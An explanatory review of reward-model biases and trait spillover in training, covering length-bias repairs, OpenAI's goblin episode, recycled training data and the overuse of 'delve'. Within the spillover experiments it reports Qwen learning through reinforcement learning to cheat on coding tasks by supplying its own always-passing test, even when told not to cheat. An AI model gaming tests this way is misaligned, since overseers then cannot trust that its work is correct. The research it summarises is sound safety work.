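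*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models for arbitrary preferences with questions that have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap in scores between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Even careful tests can contain stylistic clues. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that length still helps to predict the label in this part of *RewardBench 2*. In another part, which tests whether answers stay on topic, length and formatting are the main features that distinguish the rejected answers. The leading reward model scored 98.4% there, and some of that accuracy may come from recognising style.

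Repairs to reward models now cover more features too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as well as length, without retraining the reward model. But removing one bias may lead a policy to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and one of the best public reward models. They subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens the policy wrote.

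With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But accuracy on open-ended general-knowledge questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Policies trained without the penalty showed neither change, so the penalty was the cause. The team argues that hedging takes extra words and that reward models already tend to score it low, so a policy penalized for length becomes more assertive. This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the loss of accuracy, which might also occur because shorter answers leave less room for reasoning.

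Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect such a shift, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They keep the reward model, the repair and the test answers the same and vary only the reference model. The test results are identical, but the repair improves the policy with one reference model and makes it worse with another.

A published method for removing length bias reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled answers to different prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the recent reward models tested tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction. For three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than before and in the opposite direction. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so these are the correlations that affect a policy.

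Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published papers on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed without another replacing it. They recommend optimising at least two different models against the repaired reward model, then measuring the answers' length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.

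## How a playful personality spread goblins through ChatGPT

From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful style. The reward applied only when the model was using one optional personality, but goblins became more common in other answers too.

### From complaints to a reward signal

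After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

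GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase and the first clue to the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, each with its own system prompt, and one of the choices was "Nerdy". Its prompt described a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions in a Nerdy response, compared with any other response, was therefore:

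(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that if ChatGPT were only following an internet trend, its mentions of goblins would have been spread more evenly. But their concentration under the nerdy personality does not show that training caused them. A prompt that asks for playful language may lead any model to mention goblins more often, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more than other users do. OpenAI accepts that the prompt partly explained the pattern.

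Because mentions seemed to rise with each new model, OpenAI also suspected that training the model to follow personality instructions was contributing. For each task in reinforcement learning, it used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those containing neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This gave OpenAI a measurement of what the reward favoured, whereas after the GPT-4o update it could only suspect its thumbs-up signal.

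It takes at least 21 datasets to get 76.2%, with 16 of the 21 favouring creatures. If the reward had no bias for or against creatures, a result at least that lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the evidence is a little weaker than the 1% suggests because OpenAI picked out the most striking of several signals. The percentage also doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

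The audit also doesn't show that the word itself raised the reward model's scores, since responses with goblins may have been wittier too. One could test this by removing only the goblin and scoring the response again, as Zhang and colleagues did with bold type and emoji. Either way, the policy would learn to mention goblins, because responses that contained them received higher rewards.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

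The audit explains why goblins became common under the Nerdy prompt, but not why they appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions of them during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the prompt.

A habit can look confined to one personality even when training strengthens it by the same proportion everywhere. Suppose goblins are mentioned 78 times per 10,000 Nerdy responses and once per 10,000 other responses. If both rates triple, they become 234 and 3. Most users would still rarely see a goblin, and Nerdy responses would still contain 66.7% of all mentions.

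If both rates rose in proportion during that training, the 78-fold difference between them already existed when it began. The Nerdy reward in that run can then explain why mentions of goblins became more common, but the prompt, the choice of users or earlier training must explain most of the difference.

We would expect equal proportional growth if training had made the word more likely in general. A language model gives every candidate for the next token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. Adding 1.1 to a rare token's score roughly triples its probability, whatever the prompt. If the model had learned to mention goblins only when being nerdy, the score would have risen only after the Nerdy prompt.

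This is good evidence of spillover, although OpenAI did not report a control run without the Nerdy reward.

### The loop through recycled outputs

OpenAI describes a second way for the habit to spread. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the Nerdy reward makes goblins more common in those responses, the next model learns to mention them by imitation. It then produces more responses with goblins, which can also be used as training data.

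OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It investigated further and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Recycled data could explain why goblin mentions continued after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after that. By the figures above, retiring Nerdy should have removed about two-thirds of goblin mentions. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

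Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something more like a goblin. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. It could suppress the words but did not change the model's training.

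Imitation alone does not make a habit grow. Suppose a share s of the examples comes from an earlier model that mentions goblins at rate p, and the rest mention them at a lower rate h. A model that imitates this mixture perfectly has a rate of

s·p + (1 − s)·h

This can never exceed p. For the habit to grow, something else must favour goblins. For example, developers might keep only the highest-scoring responses, and goblins might be more common among those. Nerdy responses might also enter the data without their prompt. If they made up 1% of the examples, and goblins were 78 times as common in them as in the rest, they would raise the average rate by 77%.

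Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested such loops directly in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave small and medium-sized open models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or sycophancy, then repeatedly trained each model on its own outputs. When each round of supervised fine-tuning restarted from the original model, the trait usually persisted or faded. It rarely grew, and seldom did so reliably. One case of growing optimism did not recur in any of ten repeats with new random seeds.

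With DPO, by contrast, traits grew under a wide range of settings. In each round, the researchers marked the latest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected, then continued training from the latest model. Restarting from the original model each round mostly stopped the growth. The researchers assumed that the newer response always wins, which isn't guaranteed with real users. The results still suggest that recycled outputs are more dangerous as preference data than as examples to imitate. OpenAI mentions both uses but reports finding goblins only in the supervised data.

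### What remains unsettled

OpenAI has not published an ablation, an experiment that removes one suspected cause at a time. Separating direct spillover from recycling would take four training runs, one for each combination of having or not having the Nerdy reward and having or not having creature words in the recycled data. If the model trained with the reward but without those words still mentioned goblins outside the Nerdy prompt, that would show direct spillover. The run with creature words but no reward would show what imitation can do by itself. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data in the same clean-up, so a later fall in goblins would not show which change mattered more.

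The increase in GPT-5.5 also does not show whether the habit spread through the feedback loop or by direct spillover, because OpenAI's account leaves unclear how much of that model's training used the Nerdy reward. The Decoder says the feedback loop spread the habit to other modes, but the measurements with and without the prompt are better evidence for direct spillover.

Outside researchers can run ablations when developers publish their training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced unwanted behaviours in the open model Tülu 3 to patterns in particular batches of training examples, and checked the cause with data ablations. In closed models, they could find unwanted behaviours but not trace them to the training data. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered no, then gave 13 as the correct answer.

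### Training goblins into a model on purpose

OpenAI's account prompted a controlled experiment. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, had a model answer thousands of ordinary requests and mention a goblin in every answer. They then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to imitate these answers, using the same system prompt for every example, and measured how often goblins appeared under other prompts.

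How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When Qwen was trained under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others, which included OpenAI's instruction not to talk about creatures. When the team instead trained it under the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, it mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt, and the rate was 62 percentage points lower under others.

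The order of training mattered too. The table gives averages for three system prompts, each tested as the "special" prompt.

| Goblin training | Goblins under the special prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With the special prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the special prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. In their account, the effects of training spread widely when it changes this persona, but stay local when the training prompt evokes a very different character. As evidence, they compared the network's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no prompt. The greater the difference before training, the more the new behaviour was confined to the prompt it was trained under, with an average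 correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

The table suggests that the two routes may have reinforced each other in ChatGPT. Reusing text that mentioned goblins as general training data could have changed the default persona, so that the effects of later rewards under the Nerdy prompt spread more easily. However, the models in the table were small and imitated answers that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward that only tended to favour such answers.

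Reinforcement learning can spread a behaviour further. In another of the team's experiments, reinforcement learning under a programmer prompt taught Qwen to cheat on coding tasks by supplying its own test that always passed. Qwen cheated on 50% of tasks under that prompt and 54% under a prompt with instructions not to cheat. The team did not use reinforcement learning in its goblin experiments.

Zhao and colleagues tested a way to contain the habit. The ordinary KL penalty covers only the training prompts, so they added a second penalty for changing the model's answers when there was no system prompt. In the "helpful assistant" experiment, this reduced the rate of goblins under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61%. The method might have kept goblins within the Nerdy personality, though they would still have been unwanted there.

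Spillover is also common with traits other than odd vocabulary. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used prompts, examples, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to strengthen each of 24 traits. On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the target trait. Some effects were unwelcome, such as when supervised fine-tuning for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

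The pattern of side effects from supervised fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.71 with that in other models trained the same way, but only 0.42 with that from reinforcement learning, which is another reason for caution in applying the goblin imitation experiment to ChatGPT. Claude Opus 5.5 was given descriptions of the experiments but not their results, and its predictions for supervised fine-tuning had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the actual effects. Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment only once and relied on an AI judge, so individual effects are less certain than the overall pattern.

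### "Delve" and other overused words

A known reward caused the goblins, but the cause of ChatGPT's older habit of overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate" is less clear. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason. The words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the model was probably not just copying its pretraining text. The researchers also found no sign that the words were especially common in any national variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that they came from the English of labellers in countries such as Nigeria.

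Juzek and Ward's first test of whether people prefer such words was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of "delve". They tried again in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), where they had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 abstracts. One was only pretrained, and the other was further trained on instructions and preferences. The further-trained version used "underscore" 29 times as often and "nuanced" 84 times as often. It used 814 words significantly more than the pretrained version did, and all but one of them were also more common than in the human originals. The comparison shows that the cause lies after pretraining, but it cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of the other steps.

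For more direct evidence, the researchers recruited 400 people, mostly from Africa, to imitate the work of preference labellers. They chose between abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the words Llama had learned to favour and one with few. In the roughly 4,000 choices left after the researchers excluded careless participants, people preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

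By the formula used earlier for length, a 52.4% preference would raise the odds of such a text 2.6-fold at β = 0.1. That is enough to matter, but much less than the increase in "underscore", and each pair differed in several words. Preference also poorly explains the rise of "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. People chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", perhaps because they had come to associate the word with AI.

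The 52.4% figure is also uncertain. It differs statistically from an even split if every choice is treated as independent, but each person made up to 20 choices. Juzek and Ward's second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, and they reported its estimate of 0.524 as highly significant. But they tested that estimate against zero, and no preference would be 0.5. The published figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points, so an even split remains possible. The study makes human feedback a plausible cause of overused words, but doesn't establish it.

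The habit extends beyond English. Juzek's *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's continuations of news text with text written by people. GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning "emphasize" in 24 of the 34 languages, according to the summary in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026). If the preference labels were mostly in English, a preference learned in English may have spread to the other languages, but comparing a finished model with human writers cannot show which stage of training caused the overuse.
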